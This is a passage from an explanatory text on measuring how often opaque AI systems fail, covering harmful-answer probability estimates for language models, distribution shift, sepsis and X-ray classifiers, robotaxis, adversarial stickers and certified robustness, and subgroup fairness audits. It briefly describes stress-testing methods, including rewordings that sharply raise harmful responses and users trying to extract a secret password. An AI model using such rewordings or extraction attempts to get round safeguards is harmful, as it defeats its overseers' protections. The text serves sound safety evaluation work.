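Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so the team used importance sampling here too. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations, which made harmful answers more likely. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. To make sure the unsafe version could give every answer the original could, they blended the two models or switched back to the original partway through an answer. With 10 to 20 times fewer answers, this method produced estimates that matched those from ordinary sampling.

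That comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary answers included nothing harmful. The method's accuracy is therefore known only for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 or more, but some of its estimates are far smaller, such as a 5 in a trillion probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request. That figure could be far too low if the original model has a way of giving harmful answers that the unsafe version rarely uses. The method also requires access to the model's weights. Another AI model judges which answers are harmful, so its mistakes affect the estimate.

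Small changes in wording had large effects. For the same request to Phi-4, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful response 300 million times, to 1.5 in 1,000. An assessor who tests one phrasing of a medical question therefore can't assume the result applies to a patient who asks it differently.

Angell and colleagues also estimated the worst case among questions that nobody has tested. If F(τ) is the share of questions whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds τ is

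1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1 in 1,000 questions exceeds τ, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new questions does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The team tested the method on 7,725 rewordings, using 30% to make predictions and the rest to check them, and the predictions were accurate. But the rewordings all came from 309 requests, and a random split puts versions of almost every request on both sides, so the test shows only that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of the same requests. It doesn't show whether the method can predict the effect of new subjects.

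### Training a model to fail predictably

In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues proposed forecasting a language model's worst failures by scoring how close it comes to failing on each test question. They plot the highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, draw a straight line through them and extend it to rarer cases. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried this on real user messages marked as toxic, with a score based on the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged in size up to 32 billion weights.

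Mathematical analysis shows how forecasts of rare failures can be wrong. Chance variation tends to make the forecast slightly too high, a curved tail can make it too high or too low, and a rare kind of input that is missing from the test makes it too low. Better statistics can't solve the last problem. If a model's scores on common questions reveal little about its scores on rare ones, no forecast based on common questions will be reliable.

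Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, and made a forecast from the small set. They then adjusted the model's weights to bring the highest scores in the large set closer to the forecast. Training could also close this gap by making failures more likely. In one run without safeguards, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. To prevent this, their main method ignores any adjustment that would raise a score.

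In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. A few attempts were much more effective than the rest but so rare that the small set usually contained none. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training. Both kinds of training made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training that barely changed the model reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

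Both experiments tested the trained models on new inputs of the same kinds used in training. A robotaxi company using the method could make crashes with people carrying mirrors more predictable only if its training set already included such people.

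## Testing whether the estimate holds in new conditions and under attack

A failure rate is an average over the cases on which someone measured it, so it can change when the cases change, even if nobody touches the software. Take again the classifier that misses 5% of collapsed lungs with a chest drain and 30% of those without, or 10% overall when 80% of the patients have a drain. In an emergency department where only 20% have one, it misses

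0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%.

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it is used on. The shift here changes only the mix of patients, so a hospital that knew both miss rates could calculate the new figure without another test. But a hospital usually doesn't know which features to split the patients by, because any difference between two hospitals, from the patients' ages to the lettering in the corner of the image, might affect an opaque classifier.

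### How far the error can rise

One limit holds for any system, however it works:

error in new conditions ≤ error in old conditions + total variation distance.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of cases. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The cases that the system gets wrong are one such set, so the error rate can't rise by more than the distance. If the error rate is 3% and the distance is 0.1, the new error rate is at most 13%. This assumes that the right answer for a given case stays the same. If doctors at the new hospital define the disease differently, the bound rises by the share of cases where the two definitions give different answers.

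Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a looser bound, which would allow 23% here because it uses a distance twice as large. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) states the bound with the plain distance. Ben-David and colleagues consider the distance of little practical use because nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample without assuming something about the distributions. It also counts every difference between them, including differences that would never cause the classifier to make a mistake.

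For images, the bound usually allows any error rate, even 100%. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) points out that the distance reaches its maximum of 1 when two distributions don't overlap. X-rays from different hospitals hardly overlap. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital got only 14 of 30,450 images wrong, which puts the distance between those two hospitals at about 0.999 or more. The bound therefore allows a classifier with a 3% error rate at one hospital to be wrong about every patient at the other.

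Ben-David and colleagues proposed a narrower distance, which counts only the differences that a given type of classifier could detect. An assessor can estimate it without diagnoses by training a classifier of that type to tell the two hospitals' data apart. If the classifier can't, the distance is small. But neural networks can tell hospitals apart almost perfectly, so the narrower distance hardly helps with them. The resulting bound also includes the error of the best single classifier for both hospitals, which the assessor can't measure without diagnoses from the new hospital.

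*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) uses a different measure, the Hellinger distance, and gives what it describes as the first useful guarantees of this kind on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs. The method treats the network as a black box, but someone must still specify how far the new conditions may differ from the old ones.

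### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Testing the system at the new site is far more informative than a general bound. The best-known example in medicine is a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells patient record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a weighted sum of facts about the patient, simple enough for a person to follow, but Epic kept the details secret.

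Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. With an alert threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), but only 12% of those stays involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, so the alerts gave doctors little new information.

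One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by relying on the doctors' judgment. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments and is one of several studies in which it ranked patients poorly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

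Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems after each had switched to the new version. For each system, the researchers chose the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

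| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alerts among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alerts that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the original, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the same score means different things at different sites, so if Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common sepsis is. MetroHealth's false alert rate was a third of Oregon's, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

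Epic's own tests at three sites had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Three of the four external results fall outside that range, one below and two above. The confidence intervals, such as 0.81 to 0.83 for Michigan and 0.92 to 0.93 for MetroHealth, don't account for differences between sites, because each applies only to further patients at the same site. To predict the result at a fifth health system, an assessor has to treat the sites as the sample, and there are only four. If AUCs across sites follow a bell curve, the 95% range for the fifth runs from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1.

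The figures for the new version may also be too favourable. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught about 60% of the other 70%, or 42% of the total. Wong and colleagues also identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may itself prompt. They counted results by patient rather than by individual score, and only 2% to 4% of individual high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours.

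Every site had adjusted the model to its own patients, so the study can't show how well the model works without that step. There is also no agreement on how many outside sites are enough to test a model. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists external validation among the gaps in the standards that makers use to comply with European law.

### Equal on the test, different in use

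New conditions can also reveal differences between networks that looked identical in testing. Suppose that in the training images every collapsed lung comes with a chest drain, and that a very simple network calculates

score = a × (collapse visible) + b × (drain visible),

where each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Whenever a and b add up to 1, every sick patient scores 1 and every healthy patient scores 0. A network with a = 1 and b = 0 will find untreated patients, and one with a = 0 and b = 1 will miss them all. A test on images held back from the same data gives both a perfect result.

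D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data. They trained sets of networks that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training. The networks in each set did about equally well on the ordinary test, but their results differed on stress tests, which probe a model with specially chosen inputs. This happened in every application the team tried, including medical imaging and predictions from patient records.

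Underspecification differs from a shortcut that raises the test score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks carried information from the doctors that the rest of the image may have lacked, so using them raised the test score, and any well-trained copy of the network would have learned to do so. If the training procedure is underspecified, a better network may exist with the same test score, and whether training finds it depends on luck.

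A hospital therefore can't assume that a good result at its own site will hold after retraining, even on the same data, so it has to repeat the stress tests on the new network. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. For the X-ray classifier, the hospital could compare results for patients with and without a drain, run the whole test on images from another scanner, or erase the drain from an image and see whether the score falls. The manufacturer could also train ten copies of the network and look for patients on whom they disagree. This doesn't require knowing the patients' diagnoses, but it won't reveal a mistake that all ten copies share.

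### From simulated cases to the ward

MAI-DxO is a Microsoft system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors who ask questions, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a study, published in *Science* on October 22, in which the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference works. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians without reference works scored 22% on the hard cases, so the physicians' score depends on the test conditions too.

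The 304 hard cases give a 95% interval of about 78% to 87% for further cases of the same kind. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes the simulation. A second language model holds the case file and answers the system's questions. If the system orders a test that the patient's real doctors never ran, the second model invents a plausible result. The system did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended, so it was probably not repeating published answers.

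None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the 2025 paper could not measure how often the system raises false alarms. Its score of 83% on the journal's cases is compatible with a low or a high rate of false alarms, and the difference matters a great deal on a ward. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a serious disease that their doctors have overlooked, and the system finds 83% of them. Almost half of its warnings will be right if it also raises false alarms for 1% of the other 990 patients, but only about 1 in 13 will be right if it does so for 10%.

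The emergency cases are closer to daily practice, and the system's high score on them is evidence that its skill extends beyond rare diseases. But they are still simulated. Real patients forget things, and real tests take time, cause discomfort and may not be available. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. EconoTimes reports that the company has given no start date.

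### New cities, snow and freeways

A robotaxi company that moves to another city can reuse part of its record. If the city has the same kinds of streets in a different mix, the company can reweight its crash rates, as the hospital could with its two miss rates. Snow is harder to account for if the fleet has never driven in it. If 5% of the miles in the new city are on snow, the total variation distance between the old and new conditions is at least 0.05. The bound adds this distance to the old crash rate, so a fleet with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles could have 50,000 per million in the new city and still be within the bound. The bound therefore provides almost no information about rare failures.

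Engineers can calculate part of the effect of snow. A car's braking distance is v² / (2μg), where v is its speed, μ the grip of the tyres and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 miles per hour, a car needs about 13 metres to stop on dry asphalt (μ = 0.7) and 46 metres on packed snow (μ = 0.2). No formula gives the number of pedestrians the car's networks will miss in falling snow, so the company has to count the misses.

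By the rule of three, Waymo would have to drive about 800,000 snowy miles without an injury crash to show a rate below its human benchmark of 3.77 per million miles. For crashes that cause serious injury or death, where the benchmark is 0.21 per million miles, it would need 14 million snowy miles without one. A fleet that drives 17 million miles a month, 2% of them on snow, would take three and a half years to cover that distance. The benchmarks come from places with little snow, so Waymo would also have to find out how often human drivers crash in snow.

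The same failure can do more harm on a freeway than on a city street. A robotaxi that can't interpret a scene can often just stop. On a city street this mostly annoys people, but on a freeway a stopped car is a hazard, as the October 2025 crash around a stopped Waymo showed. Even if these failures were no more frequent per mile on freeways, each would be more likely to lead to injury. Crash rates from surface streets therefore can't establish how safe the cars are on freeways.

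A company can also restrict its cars to conditions it has tested. This works only if the cars stay within those conditions, and the Waymo in that crash didn't.

### When someone chooses the input

The new conditions discussed so far arise without anyone trying to make the system fail, but an attacker can search for inputs that cause it to fail. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier classified it as a speed limit sign. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, showed that changes too small for a person to see made a classifier label a picture of a harmless mole as malignant. Both results concern a classifier on its own, whereas a robotaxi records the stop sign in many frames and may also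 have a map that shows it.

A classifier can do very well on a test even though such inputs exist. Suppose one in a trillion of the images a scanner might produce would fool it. Those images add nothing measurable to its average error, but someone who can alter images needs only one. Random testing won't find one either. If 10,000 random alterations of an image leave the answer unchanged, then by the rule of three we can be 95% confident only that fewer than 0.03% of such alterations would change it.

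If attackers alter a share a of all images and succeed with probability g, the overall error is

(1 − a) × f + a × g,

where f is the error on ordinary images. With f = 1%, a = 0.1% and g = 90%, the total is 1.09%, so a hospital that watched only the average would hardly notice. The value of a also depends on what someone stands to gain, for instance from a false insurance claim, and it can change overnight. Past data are a poor guide to it.

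### Proving limits without understanding the model

Developers can train a network on altered images to make it harder to fool, but Kumar and colleagues note that such defences have often failed against newer attacks. Some methods instead prove that no change up to a certain size can alter the network's answer.

Randomized smoothing does this by adding random noise to the image before the network sees it. Two slightly different images don't overlap at all, but the clouds of noisy copies around them do. The total variation distance between the clouds is then well below 1, and the bound that was useless for raw images becomes useful. In the usual version, the network classifies many noisy copies and the most frequent answer wins. If that answer has a probability p above one half, no change smaller than

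R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can make another answer win. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, R is about 0.5. The proof treats the network as a black box, so it applies to a network of any size. The assessor has to estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee comes with a small, known chance of being wrong.

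In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) obtained correct answers for 49% of ImageNet photographs that were guaranteed to stay the same under any change with a total length below 0.5, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 0.5 shifts each colour value by a third of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A sticker changes the photograph by far more than this, so the guarantee does not cover it.

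Kumar and colleagues extended the method from single images to whole distributions. If the images in use differ from the test images by an average of ε, the accuracy of the smoothed network changes by at most

erf(ε / (2√2 σ)),

where erf is a standard function related to the bell curve. For an average change of a quarter of σ, this is about 10 percentage points, so an accuracy of 90% can't drop below 80%. For a change as large as σ, the guarantee falls to about 52%. The change can be a shift in colour or brightness, which alters every pixel but which a few numbers describe. The team tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. More noise gives a wider guarantee but also makes the images harder to recognise.

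Formal verification uses the network's weights to calculate the range of possible outputs for a whole range of inputs, instead of testing random samples. For example, a single unit might compute 2x − y and replace negative results with zero. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3, the output is between 0.5 and 1.1. If the hospital's alert threshold is 0.4, no input in that range can suppress the alert.

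Over many layers, the calculated ranges tend to become too wide to prove anything. An exact answer may require the program to consider every combination of which units' results are negative, and 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced ways to skip most of them and verified properties of drone collision-avoidance networks of that size. By 2022, the yearly competition for verification programs included an image classifier with 138 million weights, though only for small changes to the pixels of an input image.

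Both methods require someone to define the permitted changes mathematically. That is possible for brightness, but nobody has a formula for everything that snow does to a street or for how patients differ between two hospitals. The methods also show only that the network's answer stays the same under those changes, not whether it is correct. A classifier that looks for chest drains could pass every such check, because changing each pixel slightly doesn't remove a drain.

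## Estimating whether some groups bear more of the risk

A failure rate that remains accurate in a new hospital or city is still an average over people. An X-ray classifier that misses 10% of collapsed lungs might miss 8% in men and 12% in women, and a robotaxi might overlook children more often than adults. An assessor can sort the test cases into groups and compare their failure rates to measure such gaps without knowing how the system works. But the result depends on which type of failure rate the assessor compares, and most tests include too few people from the smaller groups.

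### Which gap to measure

| Measure | What should be equal in every group | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in missed cases | The share of sick patients whom the system misses | A miss delays urgent care, as in the X-ray queue |
| Gap in false alarms | The share of healthy patients whom the system flags | An alarm does harm itself, for instance by leading to a needless biopsy |
| Gap in calibration | The share of patients with a given score who turn out to be sick | Doctors use the score as a probability |

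Auditors often require the rates of false alarms and missed cases to both match across groups, a condition called equalized odds. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, instead choose the measure by asking who is hurt by each kind of mistake. When a hospital uses a score that predicts readmission to choose which patients get home visits from a nurse, a false alarm wastes a visit, but a miss leaves a sick patient at home without help, so the gap in missed cases matters most.

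For sepsis alerts they also choose missed cases, but at a fixed alarm rate, since a system can always miss fewer patients by raising more alarms. For a score that predicts death in intensive care, they choose calibration. Doctors use the score when they talk to families about how far to continue treatment, so if it is too high for one group, those conversations could happen too early. A robotaxi company would mainly compare how often its cars fail to detect pedestrians in each group, because those failures harm the pedestrian, while needless braking mostly affects passengers and the cars behind.

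The choice of measure can change which group appears to bear more of the risk. The network that Bissoto and colleagues trained to recognise enlarged hearts detected 60% of them in Black patients and 43% in White patients, so it missed them more often in White patients. But it also wrongly flagged 11% of normal hearts in Black patients and 6% in White patients. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients and 0.85 for White patients, so the network ranked hearts about equally well in both groups, but the threshold for flagging a heart fell at a different point in each group's range of scores.

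A hospital can't avoid the choice by demanding that every measure be equal. Suppose that 10% of group A and 20% of group B have a disease, and that a system detects 90% of sick patients and flags 10% of healthy ones in both groups. Among 1,000 people in group A, it raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so half its alarms are right. In group B, it raises 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so 69% are right. To bring that figure down to half without missing more patients, it would have to flag 22.5% of the healthy people in group B. In general,

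false alarm rate = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − miss rate),

where π is the share of the group that is sick and v is the share of alarms that are right. If π differs between two groups, the other three quantities can't all be equal unless every alarm is right. Calibrated scores run into the same conflict with equal error rates.

### How many patients a comparison needs

A good overall result rules out surprisingly little. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, calculate the lowest sensitivity that a group could have, given the overall sensitivity S and the group's share x of the cases:

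lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − S) / x.

Their example is a commercial chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84%. With that average, the product could detect as few as 66% of sick women if women make up 47% of the cases and it detects every sick man. If Asian patients make up 14% of the cases, it could miss all of them. Nobody suggests that the product does either, but only results for each group can rule it out.

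To work out how many cases such results need, let p₁ and p₂ be the true sensitivities in two groups, each with n sick patients. The observed gap varies from test to test, with a standard error of

√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

The usual test calls a gap significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true gap of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because chance makes the observed gap smaller as often as larger. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

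n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For sensitivities of 85% and 80%, n = 7.85 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 sick patients per group. Healthy patients don't count towards n, because they have no disease for the system to miss. If 10% of patients are sick, the test needs about 9,000 patients per group.

| Sensitivities compared | Sick patients per group | All patients per group, if 10% are sick | All patients per group, if 1 in 200 is sick |
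|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 80% | 900 | 9,000 | 180,000 |
| 85% and 75% | 250 | 2,500 | 49,000 |
| 85% and 70% | 120 | 1,200 | 24,000 |
| 85% and 65% | 70 | 700 | 14,000 |

In the earlier example, 1 in 200 X-rays showed a collapsed lung and the hospital took 50,000 X-rays a year. If half the patients are women, that hospital would need about seven years to detect a five-point gap in sensitivity between women and men. Extra patients from a large group only partly make up for having few from a small one. Even with unlimited data on everyone else, the hospital would need about 500 sick patients from a group with a sensitivity of 80% to detect the same gap. If that group made up 5% of its patients, collecting that many would take 40 years.

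Walston and colleagues applied a less demanding standard to studies of AI that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points for each sex, a study needs at least 139 male and 139 female patients with tuberculosis. They concluded that 14 of 21 datasets may be too small. Detecting a difference between a sensitivity of 90% in one sex and 85% in the other would take about 680 patients of each sex by the formula above, nearly five times as many.

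### Crossing attributes

Comparing men with women, and then young people with old, can fail to reveal a gap that affects only some combinations of sex and age. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of cases in young women and old men, and 25% in young men and old women. If the four groups are equally large, the miss rate is 15% for each sex and each age group. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified patients as healthy more often if they were Black and female than if they were White and male.

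To find such gaps, the assessor has to split the data by several attributes at once, and the groups shrink quickly. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups give 40 combinations. Adding three makes of scanner raises that to 120.

Even very large studies can have few cases in each subgroup. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used images from 45,602 women to examine what would happen if Google's AI replaced the second of the two people who read each mammogram in British screening. The women had a total of 723 cancers, including those found up to 39 months later. The team compared results by features such as age, ethnicity and X-ray machine, and 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers.

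Dividing 723 cancers evenly among 40 combinations would leave about 18 in each. Sensitivity in this study was close to 50%, because the study counted cancers found only years after screening. With 18 cancers, a comparison with all the other women would have 80% power only for sensitivity gaps of about 33 percentage points or more.

Testing many groups also produces false findings. If 29 independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of finding a gap that doesn't exist, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁹, or 77%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. That brings the chance of any false finding back to about 5%, but detecting the gap between 85% and 80% then takes about 1,800 sick patients per group instead of 900.

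### The smallest gap a test can detect

Some groups are so small that even excluding every member would not be statistically significant evidence of unequal treatment. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives these limits for decisions that favour some people over others. For example, an algorithm might select 10% of patients for extra care but nobody from a group of 20. If it treated everyone alike, the chance of selecting none of them would be 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so bad luck remains a reasonable explanation. The chance falls to the usual cut-off of 2.5% only when the group has 35 members, which the paper gives as the minimum.

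The limit depends on how common the unfavourable decision is. If the algorithm turned down half of all patients, nine rejections in a group of ten would be enough. The same paper criticises the widespread practice of calling any gap above a fixed size, such as 20 points, unfair. A fixed limit is the same for a group of ten as for a group of 10,000, so chance alone will often put small groups over it, while real gaps in large groups can stay below it.

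*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tested how often an audit finds a known gap. The researchers built a 15-point gap into their data and varied the number of positive cases, which correspond to sick patients, in the affected group. The audit confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs with five positive cases and about 95% of runs with 120. Five cases are too few for the audit to be much use, because a test at this level should flag about 5% of groups that have no gap.

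Groups of that size are typical when attributes are crossed. The same paper used a standard US census dataset, where the task is to predict who has a high income. Crossing up to four attributes in a training set of 4,522 people produced 228 groups, with an average of 4.9 positive cases each.

Two auditors with the same data could also reach opposite conclusions if they used different statistical methods. *FairTree* (2026) compared several methods on simulated data with a known gap between two groups. When the gap was moderate, a permutation test almost never found it. This test shuffles the group labels to see how large a gap chance would produce. A "fluctuation" test often found the gap, even when the smaller group made up only 20% of a sample of 500. SliceLine, a program that searches for groups with high error rates, found it at most 36% of the time.

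### Why no significant gap doesn't mean fairness

A test may find no significant gap because the system is fair or because the test included too few patients. In an audit by Roy and colleagues using simulated patients, error rates differed by 11 points between age groups on average, but the difference was not significant for any of 16 diseases. The audit could reliably detect age gaps only if they were at least 33 points, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether the model was fair to older patients. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling such a group "unresolved" and reporting its size, its confidence interval and the smallest gap that the test could have detected.

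To show that a system is fair, an assessor can presume it is unfair until the data show otherwise. The assessor sets the largest acceptable gap in advance, and a group passes only if the whole confidence interval for its gap lies within that margin. If the true sensitivity is 85% in both groups, the assessor needs about 800 sick patients per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point disadvantage, nearly as many as are needed to detect a real five-point gap.

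*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used a five-point margin to check whether AI was worse than the first human reader in any group of women. In one of ten bands of neighbourhood deprivation, the AI's sensitivity was seven points higher than the reader's, but the interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. The band failed the test because it included too few cancers to rule out the AI being more than five points worse.

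Warren and colleagues report no notable differences between AI-assisted and fully human reading in any subgroup, but warn that the groups were small. For women examined on Siemens machines, AI-assisted reading detected 5.7 percentage points fewer cancers, with an interval from 14.3 points fewer to no difference. That result is based on 35 cancers and is compatible with either a serious problem or no problem.

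An assessor can pool similar groups or combine data from several hospitals, but pooling groups hides any differences between them. When pooling is not enough, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests using other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how group membership could affect them, though much of this evidence is also missing for an opaque system.

### What manufacturers report

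Most buyers of medical AI can't check whether a system performs worse for some groups, because they have no results by group. Walston and colleagues found 545 published studies that tested commercial radiology AI, covering 252 products. Only 77 gave both the number of patients in a group and the results for that group. Of the 366 studies that recorded how many men and women they included, 59 gave results by sex. Forty-five studies reported race or ethnicity, and 8 of those gave results by it. Recent studies were not significantly more likely than older ones to give results by group.

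Public documents from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, contain even less. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices the agency cleared between 1995 and 2023. The documents described the demographics of the test population for 31 devices (4.5%) and mentioned some assessment of bias for 60 (8.7%), usually by sex or age.

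Reporting has improved since then. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The public summaries gave the sex of the people tested for 43.5% of the devices and their race or ethnicity for 15.5%. An earlier review had found race or ethnicity reported for only 3.6% of devices up to 2023. However, a summary can state who was tested without giving results for each group.

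The gap in reporting also exists outside the United States. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined 20 products approved in Japan and found no reported results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of them.

Manufacturers may have results that they don't publish. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that submissions to the FDA can include subgroup analyses, which are used mostly to write the device's label. A hospital can ask for these analyses before it buys the device. But nobody has results for people who were never tested, and according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, trials of these devices almost universally excluded children.

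### When the right answers are biased

All these comparisons depend on the test's record of who is sick being correct. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a case in which the record was wrong. US health systems used a commercial algorithm, of a type that affects millions of patients, to choose people for extra-care programmes. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

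The algorithm's makers had trained it to predict health care costs rather than illness, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients have less access to care, which is partly why less money is spent on them than on equally sick White patients. Even perfect cost predictions would therefore have given Black patients scores too low for their needs. Correcting the bias would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

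An audit that compared the scores with actual costs would have found little wrong, because patients with the same score cost about the same whatever their race. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness in the patients' records. They could do this without knowing how the algorithm worked, but they had to know what it had been trained to predict.

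The X-ray classifier could have a similar problem if the audit checks it against radiologists' reports. Suppose that radiologists find 95 of every 100 collapsed lungs in men but only 80 in women, and that the classifier detects 90% of those they find and none of those they miss. The measured sensitivity would be 90% for both sexes, but the true sensitivity would be 85.5% for men and 72% for women.

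### Reading race from an X-ray

Equal error rates can also mislead when nobody knows what produced them. Developers sometimes leave race out of a model's data to prevent bias, but a model can still detect it in medical images. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists can't do. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had not supplied the training data.

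The team could not find out how the networks predicted race. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diseases predicted it with an AUC of 0.61, so neither could account for the result. The networks could still predict race after the team filtered the images so heavily that a radiologist could not recognise them as X-rays.

Later research has explained part of this. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias* (2024), William Lotter found that how hospitals take and process the images affects the networks' predictions of race. These technical settings differed somewhat between racial groups in the datasets he studied, and adjusting for the differences reduced a known gap in missed diagnoses. He did not claim that the settings account for the whole effect.

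A network that can be trained to recognise race may not use race to diagnose disease. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), by Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues, found that disease classifiers do use demographic information as a shortcut. Removing the link between demographics and the predictions closed the gaps between groups on data from the original hospitals. The models that were fairest on that data were often no longer the fairest on data from other hospitals.

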